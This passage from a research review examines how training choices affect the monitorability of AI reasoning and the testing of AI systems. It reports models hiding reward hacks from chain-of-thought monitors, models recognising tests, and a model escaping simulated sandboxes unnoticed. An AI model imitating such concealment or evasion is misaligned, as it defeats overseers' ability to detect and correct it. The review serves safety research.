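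For Llama and Gemma, RLVR models also had more trouble than fine-tuned models following reasoning from runs with other seeds. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, so an overseer couldn't rely on one trained model to read another's reasoning. Chance may therefore affect how a model writes as well as which goal it learns. However, part of the gap probably arises because the fine-tuned models all imitated the same example solutions, which would make their reasoning easier for one another to follow. The pattern was reversed for Qwen, whose RLVR models followed one another's reasoning better than its fine-tuned models did.

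The experiments don't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped. Sullivan and Koller varied the learning rate, batch size, sampling temperature and other settings, but not the strength of the KL penalty. Every RLVR run also used DAPO's raised upper limit on updates, which helps to preserve entropy, so the experiments don't show the effect of that limit either. Xiong and colleagues mention a 2025 study, *Reasoning under pressure* by MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, which found that KL penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability after controlling for accuracy.

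In theory, a KL penalty towards a readable reference model should discourage gibberish. Suppose the reference produces an illegible passage once in a million responses, and training would raise this to half of all responses. The KL divergence would be about 6.2. At a strength of 0.1, the penalty would subtract 0.62 from the reward, a large amount when a correct answer adds 1. At 0.001, it would subtract 0.006, so training would favor illegible reasoning if it raised accuracy by even one percentage point.

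### Narrow reasoning and readable reasoning

The two studies measured different things, so their findings on RLVR don't necessarily conflict. Xiong and colleagues found that it often made reasoning easier to monitor, while Sullivan and Koller found that it could make reasoning harder to follow. Entropy doesn't show whether people can read the reasoning. A model that always uses the same private shorthand has an entropy of zero, even though people can't read it. One that chooses evenly among eight plain-English explanations has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1, and people can read all of them.

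How a diversity method affects monitoring therefore probably depends on what it varies. A large entropy bonus would probably make the reasoning harder to read, since it makes nonsense more common. A reward for different strategies doesn't directly affect the wording in this way, but it could still make monitoring harder because unusual reasoning would stand out less. A weaker KL penalty would do less to keep the language close to the reference model's.

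Reasoning can also be readable and consistent while omitting important information. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, Google's researchers applied training pressure directly to the written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

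### Training for monitorability

Developers may not have to choose between varied outputs and informative reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. The program samples several pieces of reasoning z₁ to zₙ for the same prompt x, each followed by an output o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

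where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. It compares how probable the output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is on average after all the samples.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after the reasoning from each of three other samples. The average over all four is 30%, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability were 90% after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict the output. The reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which can't exceed the entropy of the output. This training method therefore needs some diversity in outputs, because a policy that always gives the same output earns no reward, however clearly it explains itself.

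A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. The penalty resembles a KL penalty but lets the model change what it reasons about. They also give the same reward to all samples whose reasoning is informative enough to pass a threshold, which focuses training on the least informative reasoning.

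They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while hiding its tricks from a monitor.

| Model | Hacks the monitor caught | Honest work it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New training with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| New training without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share of hacks caught only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement. Multiplying the true-positive and true-negative rates gives 0.36 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. A developer who looked only at this number would prefer the version without the penalty, even though it leads to five times as many false alarms and far fewer correct programs.

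In another test, Anwar and colleagues had trained a 120-billion-parameter model to shorten its reasoning. A judge rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, and the average rating on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, stress that the method needs no monitor or labels during training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor. Fu and colleagues object that the method can reward information unrelated to what an overseer wants to know. A model might also become easier to monitor by behaving differently rather than by revealing what it was already doing, and an overseer can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

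Fu and colleagues train models to describe how hints and other pressures in the prompt affect them. They compare three methods: imitating a fixed set of good explanations, reinforcement learning with a judge, and learning from feedback on the model's own responses. All three generally improved monitorability on both the upper and lower bounds, but the bounds didn't always agree. In one test of a 4-billion-parameter model, the score based on the upper bound rose 12.5 points while the one based on the lower bound fell 6.2. Xiong and colleagues' results use only the upper bound.

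### Frontier models

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale used then had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It studies models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning and to control what the written reasoning contains, either of which could make monitoring harder.

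The first ability improved with some changes to the network's architecture and with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts existing text, so lower is better. It doesn't measure how varied the model's own answers are. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that this ability improves as perplexity falls. If this relationship holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will make written reasoning less necessary, whatever developers do about entropy or KL penalties.

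Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second ability, control over reasoning. Earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI found that this control decreased with more training after pretraining, so training can change it in either direction. How this control relates to monitorability is also uncertain. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which instruction the models had to follow and how the researchers measured monitorability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

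Tests of recent models also suggest that their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's report that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The researchers compared finished models that differ in size, architecture and data, so their results can't isolate the effect of preserving diversity.

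According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

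AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of the Mythos model's test runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

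## Does diversity-driven search produce networks that are easier to understand?

Some networks from an open-ended search are much easier to understand than ordinary networks with the same output, but nobody has shown that diversity is the reason. Most of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred small neural networks that draw pictures. This evidence is about the internal structure of networks, not their goals.

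### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder ran from 2008 to about 2016. A user saw 15 pictures, each from a different network, and chose one or more as parents. The program then made new networks from them with a variant of NEAT, the algorithm that Lehman and Stanley used in their maze experiments. Users could publish pictures they liked, and others could breed from those. Users had no fixed target, so someone who had bred an egg and saw a teapot among its offspring could pursue the teapot instead.

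Each network draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each neuron in the network also produces one number for every pixel. Researchers can turn those numbers into colours and see the neuron's entire behaviour as a picture. They can't do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

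Some neurons apply unusual functions, such as a sine wave or the bell-shaped curve 2exp(−x²) − 1. The bell curve has the same value at x and −x (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5), so a single neuron can produce a pattern with matching left and right halves. Later neurons that use this pattern as input can produce symmetric patterns too.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They converted it to a conventional layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers and activation functions, to draw the same skull. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, started out random, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusted them all to reduce the error. After 100,000 updates, the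 two networks' skulls looked identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. This network has only 24 distinct internal pictures. The trained network's internal pictures are a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output.

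Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated portrait might also change the foliage behind it. A unified factored representation is the opposite kind, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

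The function y = |x|, a test case in Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, makes fracture easier to see. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

- Unified: k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]
- Fractured: a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

If k, a and b are all 1, the outputs are identical, so the difference is visible only when someone changes a weight. Changing k to 0.5 makes both arms of the V less steep, but changing a to 0.5 affects only the right arm.

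Kumar and colleagues did the same with the skulls, changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Changing weights in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers chose which examples to show, aiming for representative ones that presented both networks at their best, and they released the full set.

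They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. The disorder also remained when they trained networks with only ReLU, a standard activation function. To test whether the trained network had tidy concepts spread across combinations of neurons, they redrew its internal pictures along the main directions in which its activity varied. The pictures became only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, and again only the Picbreeder skull changed coherently. The disorder is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of looking at neurons one by one, although the comparison relies on people's visual judgement of three pictures.

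In a more objective test, Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and then measured the damage to the rest. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks had preserved the original pictures better than the gradient-trained networks, even though the researchers had searched for the best sizes and settings for the gradient-trained ones. When the networks were instead trained to paint an X on one side of the skull, both kinds were badly damaged. The Picbreeder networks' advantage therefore depends on whether the new task fits their existing structure.

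### What caused the difference?

Picbreeder was open-ended, but unlike novelty search it didn't directly reward difference. It left out the part of NEAT that protects diversity in the population, because users' varied tastes already kept the population diverse. The comparison with gradient descent also involves several other differences between the two methods.

Users chose the parents in Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetry and regularity. Users may also have preferred pictures that produced interesting offspring, which would favour networks where changing a weight alters the picture in a meaningful way. If so, the weight tests measured a property that users had been selecting for.

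The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, while gradient descent had to adjust a full-sized network from the start. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, well before anything looked like a skull, and later networks built on it. The bell curves and sine waves can't explain the difference by themselves, because the trained network had them too, but they may have made it easier for Picbreeder users to find symmetry early.

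The three pictures are also notable finds from a collection of thousands, and less successful networks might be messier. This is less of a concern given a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, cited by Kumar and colleagues, which found that well-organized networks are common in Picbreeder.

A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley comes closer to isolating the effect of the search. They ran NEAT without human users, using Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals, so growth alone doesn't seem to produce compact networks. But the experiment both removed the people and added a target, and a network's size is only a rough guide to its organization.

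Later work shows that gradient descent can produce tidier networks if researchers also restrict the wiring or prune neurons. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but trained its weights from random starting values. With the right settings, its internal pictures became partly organized, and many were symmetrical. They also trained ordinary networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its remaining pictures clearer.

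Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights they could change slightly while a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) still recognized the object in the picture. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero with the same number of weights, so size alone didn't determine the score. The number of layers also affected it, and the best number differed between pictures. However, a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes this test, so a high score doesn't show that the weights control anything meaningful.

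Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a penalty for irregular internal pictures. A second network tries to compress each neuron's picture and reconstruct it, and the main network is trained to reduce

drawing error + λ · reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the second network has to reconstruct all 65,536 values in a neuron's picture from only two numbers and a label for the neuron's layer and activation function. This is much easier if the picture is regular. The penalty produced more symmetrical neurons in a network that draws the butterfly, but the results varied with the random seed, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

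Lehman and Stanley also used gradient descent to add some of the missing structure. Penalizing the network during initial training for treating the butterfly's left and right sides differently reduced later damage by 47%. Training new networks to imitate how a Picbreeder network groups pixels reduced the damage in three of four tests. These experiments show that a network can have some of the same advantages without coming from an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues' method didn't need a Picbreeder network to imitate or a researcher to specify the symmetry in advance.

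### Replacing the people with AI models

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human users (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The models chose parents, published pictures and rated one another's work. Their instructions were to evolve images that resembled familiar objects, but they had no particular picture to aim for.

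The researchers examined one network from these runs that also drew a skull. Changing its weights usually altered the picture smoothly and left it still looking like a skull. But they found no weight that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network therefore seemed to fall between the human-bred skull and the gradient-trained one.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single network whose skull was cruder than the original. Earle and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that their network evolved through NEAT while the gradient-trained one had a fixed structure. They showed the weights that changed the most pixels, which may have made their network look worse beside examples chosen to show the human-bred skull at its best.

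They also tested whether random choices made the collection of pictures more varied. At each step, the program had a fixed probability of replacing the model's decision with a random one. Each experiment produced 2,000 pictures, and the researchers repeated it with six seeds. The first score in the table measures how well the collection covers 1,824 everyday objects. The other two measure how widely the pictures, and written descriptions of them, are spread out. Higher scores mean better coverage on the first measure and more variety on the other two.

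| How parents were chosen | Everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no random choices | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 25% random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, 75% random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| All random, but a model still chose starting pictures and rated results | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
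| People in the original Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

A moderate amount of randomness increased variety without lowering the score for everyday objects, although Earle and colleagues judged the pictures less sharp and refined. More randomness also lowered the object score. The models kept reusing the same few pictures as starting points, so the results were still closely related even though they looked more varied.

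Giving the models different personalities, such as a detective revisiting a cold case, increased variety more. With 1,000 personalities, the descriptions were slightly more varied than those of the human collection. But 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that showed nothing recognizable, and these may have inflated the score by attracting many different descriptions.

Earle and colleagues didn't compare the insides of networks from these conditions, so their experiment doesn't show whether variety makes networks easier to understand. To find out, researchers could start every search with the same small networks and let them grow in the same way, changing only whether selection favours novelty, a fixed picture or a mixture of both. Judges who don't know which search produced each network would then need to compare many networks that draw equally good pictures.

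### Do large networks have the same problem?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations. They report that GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total every time when the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that the model used different mechanisms to add different kinds of object. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but, as with the two skulls, the correct output doesn't show whether it had learned a single method of addition or a larger collection of separate ones.

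The evidence from newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 did 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They also cite studies that found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent a topic more neatly after seeing more data about it.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason why ordinary training might sometimes lead transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to represent independent things separately. Suppose a model has to track ten independent things, each with three possible states. A single representation of every combination needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 dimensions, but separate representations need only 10 × 2 = 20. A network with limited space therefore benefits greatly from separating them,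 even without a diverse search.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried their penalty on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In a standard training setup, the model typically took 98,000 updates to solve almost all the problems it hadn't trained on. The most effective version of the penalty reduced this to 8,000. But without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, another version of the penalty succeeded in only one of eight runs. The experiment shows that encouraging regularity can speed up learning, but it doesn't test whether the resulting network is easier to understand.

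### What readable parts would tell an overseer

If large networks had the same tidy structure as the Picbreeder skull, they would probably be easier to inspect and correct. An engineer could find the part of a delivery robot's network that detects lamps, weaken it, and see what changed. Lehman and Stanley's results suggest that retraining the robot in one situation might also disrupt its behaviour less in others, if the correction fits the network's existing structure. These benefits are less certain when the search also invents unfamiliar architectures, because existing inspection tools might not work on them.

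Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations may partly explain why large models are so hard to interpret. Sheppard and colleagues warn that a network people can't interpret isn't necessarily fractured, because it may be well organized in an unfamiliar way.

Even a perfectly readable network might not reveal its goal. The robot's network might have one clear part that detects lit lamps and another that represents the ward that ordered the medicine. In the mock-up, both would point to the same door on every trip. Finding the part that detects lamps wouldn't show that the robot was following them, because it might need to detect them for some other reason. To find out which part controls the robot's route, the engineer would still have to change each one or put a lit lamp over the wrong door.

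Internal evidence can also suggest the wrong goal, as the critic network's estimates did in the CoinRun experiments. But readable parts could still help engineers work out what to test, a problem that behavioural tests leave unsolved. An engineer who had never thought about lamps might find the part that detects them and realize that the robot could be following the light.

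## Does diversity make testing harder, or does it help the overseer?

Testing a varied collection of policies takes much more work than testing one, but diversity can also make problems easier to find. It helps most clearly when the tests or the overseers are diverse, which doesn't require the system people use to be diverse. The evidence below is about behaviour rather than learned goals, although one study asked language models about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

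### The cost of finding a rare behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot does something odd with probability p on each trip, independently of its other trips. The chance of missing this behaviour in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that number has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Engineers therefore need to watch about 1,500 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on 1 trip in 500. If they see nothing odd in that many trips, they can be 95% confident that the rate of odd behaviour is below 1 in 500, but not that it is zero.

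Finding one failure is also different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. In 1,500 trips, the engineers would expect to see the 1-in-500 behaviour only three times, so their estimate of its rate would typically be off by more than half. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 50,000 trips.

The formula works only if trips in testing resemble trips in use. A robot that follows lamps could make a million correct deliveries in the mock-up and still fail in use. Language models pose another problem because they can often recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests, depending on the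 kind of test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will understate the risk however many trials there are.

Williams and colleagues make testing more realistic by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that people had with an earlier model. For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from difficult prompts. But one habit, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times as common as predicted. The method can also still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1 million.

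### Testing many policies

If the hospital wants to be able to use any of its 200 policies, the engineers have to test each one. At 1,500 trips per policy, that makes 300,000 trips. Even then, a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 500 trips has a 5% chance of not appearing in a policy's tests, so if all 200 policies had one such behaviour, the engineers would expect to miss ten.

| What the engineers test | What they have a 95% chance of finding | Trips |
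|---|---|---|
| One policy | A 1-in-500 behaviour in that policy | 1,500 |
| 200 policies separately | A 1-in-500 behaviour in any particular policy | 300,000 |
| 200 policies separately | Every such behaviour, if all 200 policies have one | 826,000 |
| A random mix of the 200 | A behaviour that occurs on 1 in 500 trips overall | 1,500 |

Testing the mix takes few trips because it measures only the average. If one policy misbehaves on 1 in 500 of its own trips, the mix misbehaves on 1 trip in 100,000, which again takes about 300,000 trips to find. The average may be all that matters for late deliveries, but it is a poor guide if the hospital might later use one of the policies by itself.

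The engineers can avoid most of this extra testing by choosing one policy, freezing it so that it learns nothing further, and testing only that one. The variety in the rest of the archive then doesn't matter, nor does the fact that another random seed might have produced an odd goal, as happened with a few of the maze agents. But a common reason for keeping an archive is to have another policy to use if the robot is damaged. If the hospital switches to one, the engineers have to test that policy too.

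The engineers also need to run new trials on the policy they choose. Suppose all 200 policies fail on 1% of trips and the engineers test each one 100 times. About 73 will have a perfect record by luck, so a perfect record is no reason to think a policy is better than the others. The search can have the same problem. According to *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), quality-diversity methods usually evaluate each solution only once. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) reports that when results are noisy, the archive tends to fill with solutions that had lucky evaluations. Evaluating every candidate many times would reduce the problem, but it takes a lot of computation and can hamper exploration.

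### What varied behaviour reveals

Variety within a single policy can reduce the number of samples needed in testing. In the coding assistant example, adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty of 1 raised the exploit's probability from 2.7% to 12%, which cuts the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it from about 110 to 24. This isn't worthwhile if the policy stays that way, since the exploit is easier to find only because it is more common. A developer can instead sample the model's answers more randomly in testing than in use. Those tests show more of what the model might do, but they don't measure how often it will do it in use.

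At the other extreme, a policy might always take its most probable action. If the engineers repeat exactly the same trip 1,500 times, they get the same result every time and learn nothing after the first trip. To learn more, they have to vary the situation.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. For each request, they first had each model choose the most probable word at every step, then took 10,000 random samples.

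| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may overstate the problem, because more answers give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so sampling one prompt many times can't replace testing varied prompts.

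The narrowness of a language model's predictions can also depend on what it is reading. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B's median entropy per token was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Those texts differ in many ways, so they also had five models read one another's replies to the same prompts. Every model was more certain about what came next when it read its own replies than when it read the others'. Llama's base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such difference.

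A model's next words become harder to predict when someone else's text appears in the conversation, so an overseer who samples only ordinary conversations may see the model at its most uniform. This is a reason to test a collapsed policy with unfamiliar inputs, but less predictable words don't mean that the model has started to pursue a different goal.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests miss

A set of safe answers may still contain evidence of risk, because the model may have been closer to a bad answer on some prompts than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer to n prompts is

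1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, which a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will get. They convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and let Q(n) be the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, for large n, many distributions roughly follow

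log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. This assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, 1 prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above 4.6%, and 1 in 100,000 will have one above 13%. A developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts, and perhaps seen no bad answers, can therefore predict that wider use will include prompts that often produce them.

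Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave a model many standing instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

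These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover new uses that people find for a model. The experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it would do.

The method also needs some variation in the model's answers. If a model always gives its most probable answer and the tester sees only the answers, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, and if all the answers are safe, the tester has nothing to extrapolate from. Developers can get around this by reading the probabilities directly from the network or by sampling answers at random. Random sampling takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

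### Searching for failures

Testers can also use quality-diversity search to find varied ways for a system to fail. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) suggested this as a way to reveal rare but important failures that might otherwise be missed. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) applied it to software that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The person wants to reach one of several bottles on a table, and the software tries to infer which one and move the arm towards it.

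They used MAP-Elites to search for scenarios instead of policies. Each scenario set the positions of the bottles and how far a simulated user strayed from a straight path at five points. Scenarios scored higher the longer the robot took, up to a limit of ten seconds. One version of the grid sorted scenarios by the distance between the bottles and the total amount the user strayed. Another replaced the second measure with an estimate of how rational the user's movements were. Each cell stored the worst failure found for its combination of values.

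The table shows how much of the grid each method filled with 10,000 scenarios, averaged over five trials.

| Search method | Two bottles, user's rationality | Two bottles, user's straying | Three bottles, user's straying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| Search for the single worst scenario | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

A nearly perfect user, one who stays within a tenth of the maximum deviation at all five points, would turn up in only one in 100,000 random scenarios. MAP-Elites reaches such cases by making small changes to scenarios it has already found.

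In the most surprising failure among those cases, one bottle stood directly behind the other. The user steered almost perfectly towards the far one, but the robot stopped at the near one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the software's cost function, which made the robot too confident about any bottle it came close to. When they removed the part responsible, the robot reached the right bottle. The simulated user had also pushed the joystick only weakly at that point, and a real user could have freed the robot by pushing harder. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real robot, so the problem wasn't just a quirk of the simulator.

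Nobody had chosen a descriptor for bottles standing in a line. The search found the problem because it had to look for failures among nearly perfect users, where the researchers expected few. Descriptors can therefore lead to discoveries their designers didn't anticipate, but only in scenarios the simulator can produce. A search of hospital scenarios, for example, would find the problem with the lamps only if the program could move them. A filled cell also doesn't show how often its failure would occur in practice.

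The software under test stayed the same, so a developer can get this benefit from diversity without deploying a diverse system. Researchers also use quality-diversity search to find varied weaknesses in language models so that developers can fix them.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. This fails when both make the same mistake, so an overseer should benefit from models that differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity on multiple-choice questions with

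κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models would choose the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 65.3%. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. A κ of zero would mean that they agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

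Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this arises because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model got 41%.

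A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. But among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations, and the models date from early 2025 or before. To show that similarity causes the problems, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Training that preserves diversity might do this, but Goel and colleagues didn't test it.

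Using models from different developers may not provide enough diversity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges with average correlation φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

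which gives 2.18 for this panel. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about 9% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, style of prompt or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

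Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a modest increase in diversity may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more diverse pair can therefore be worse if one of its members is less accurate.

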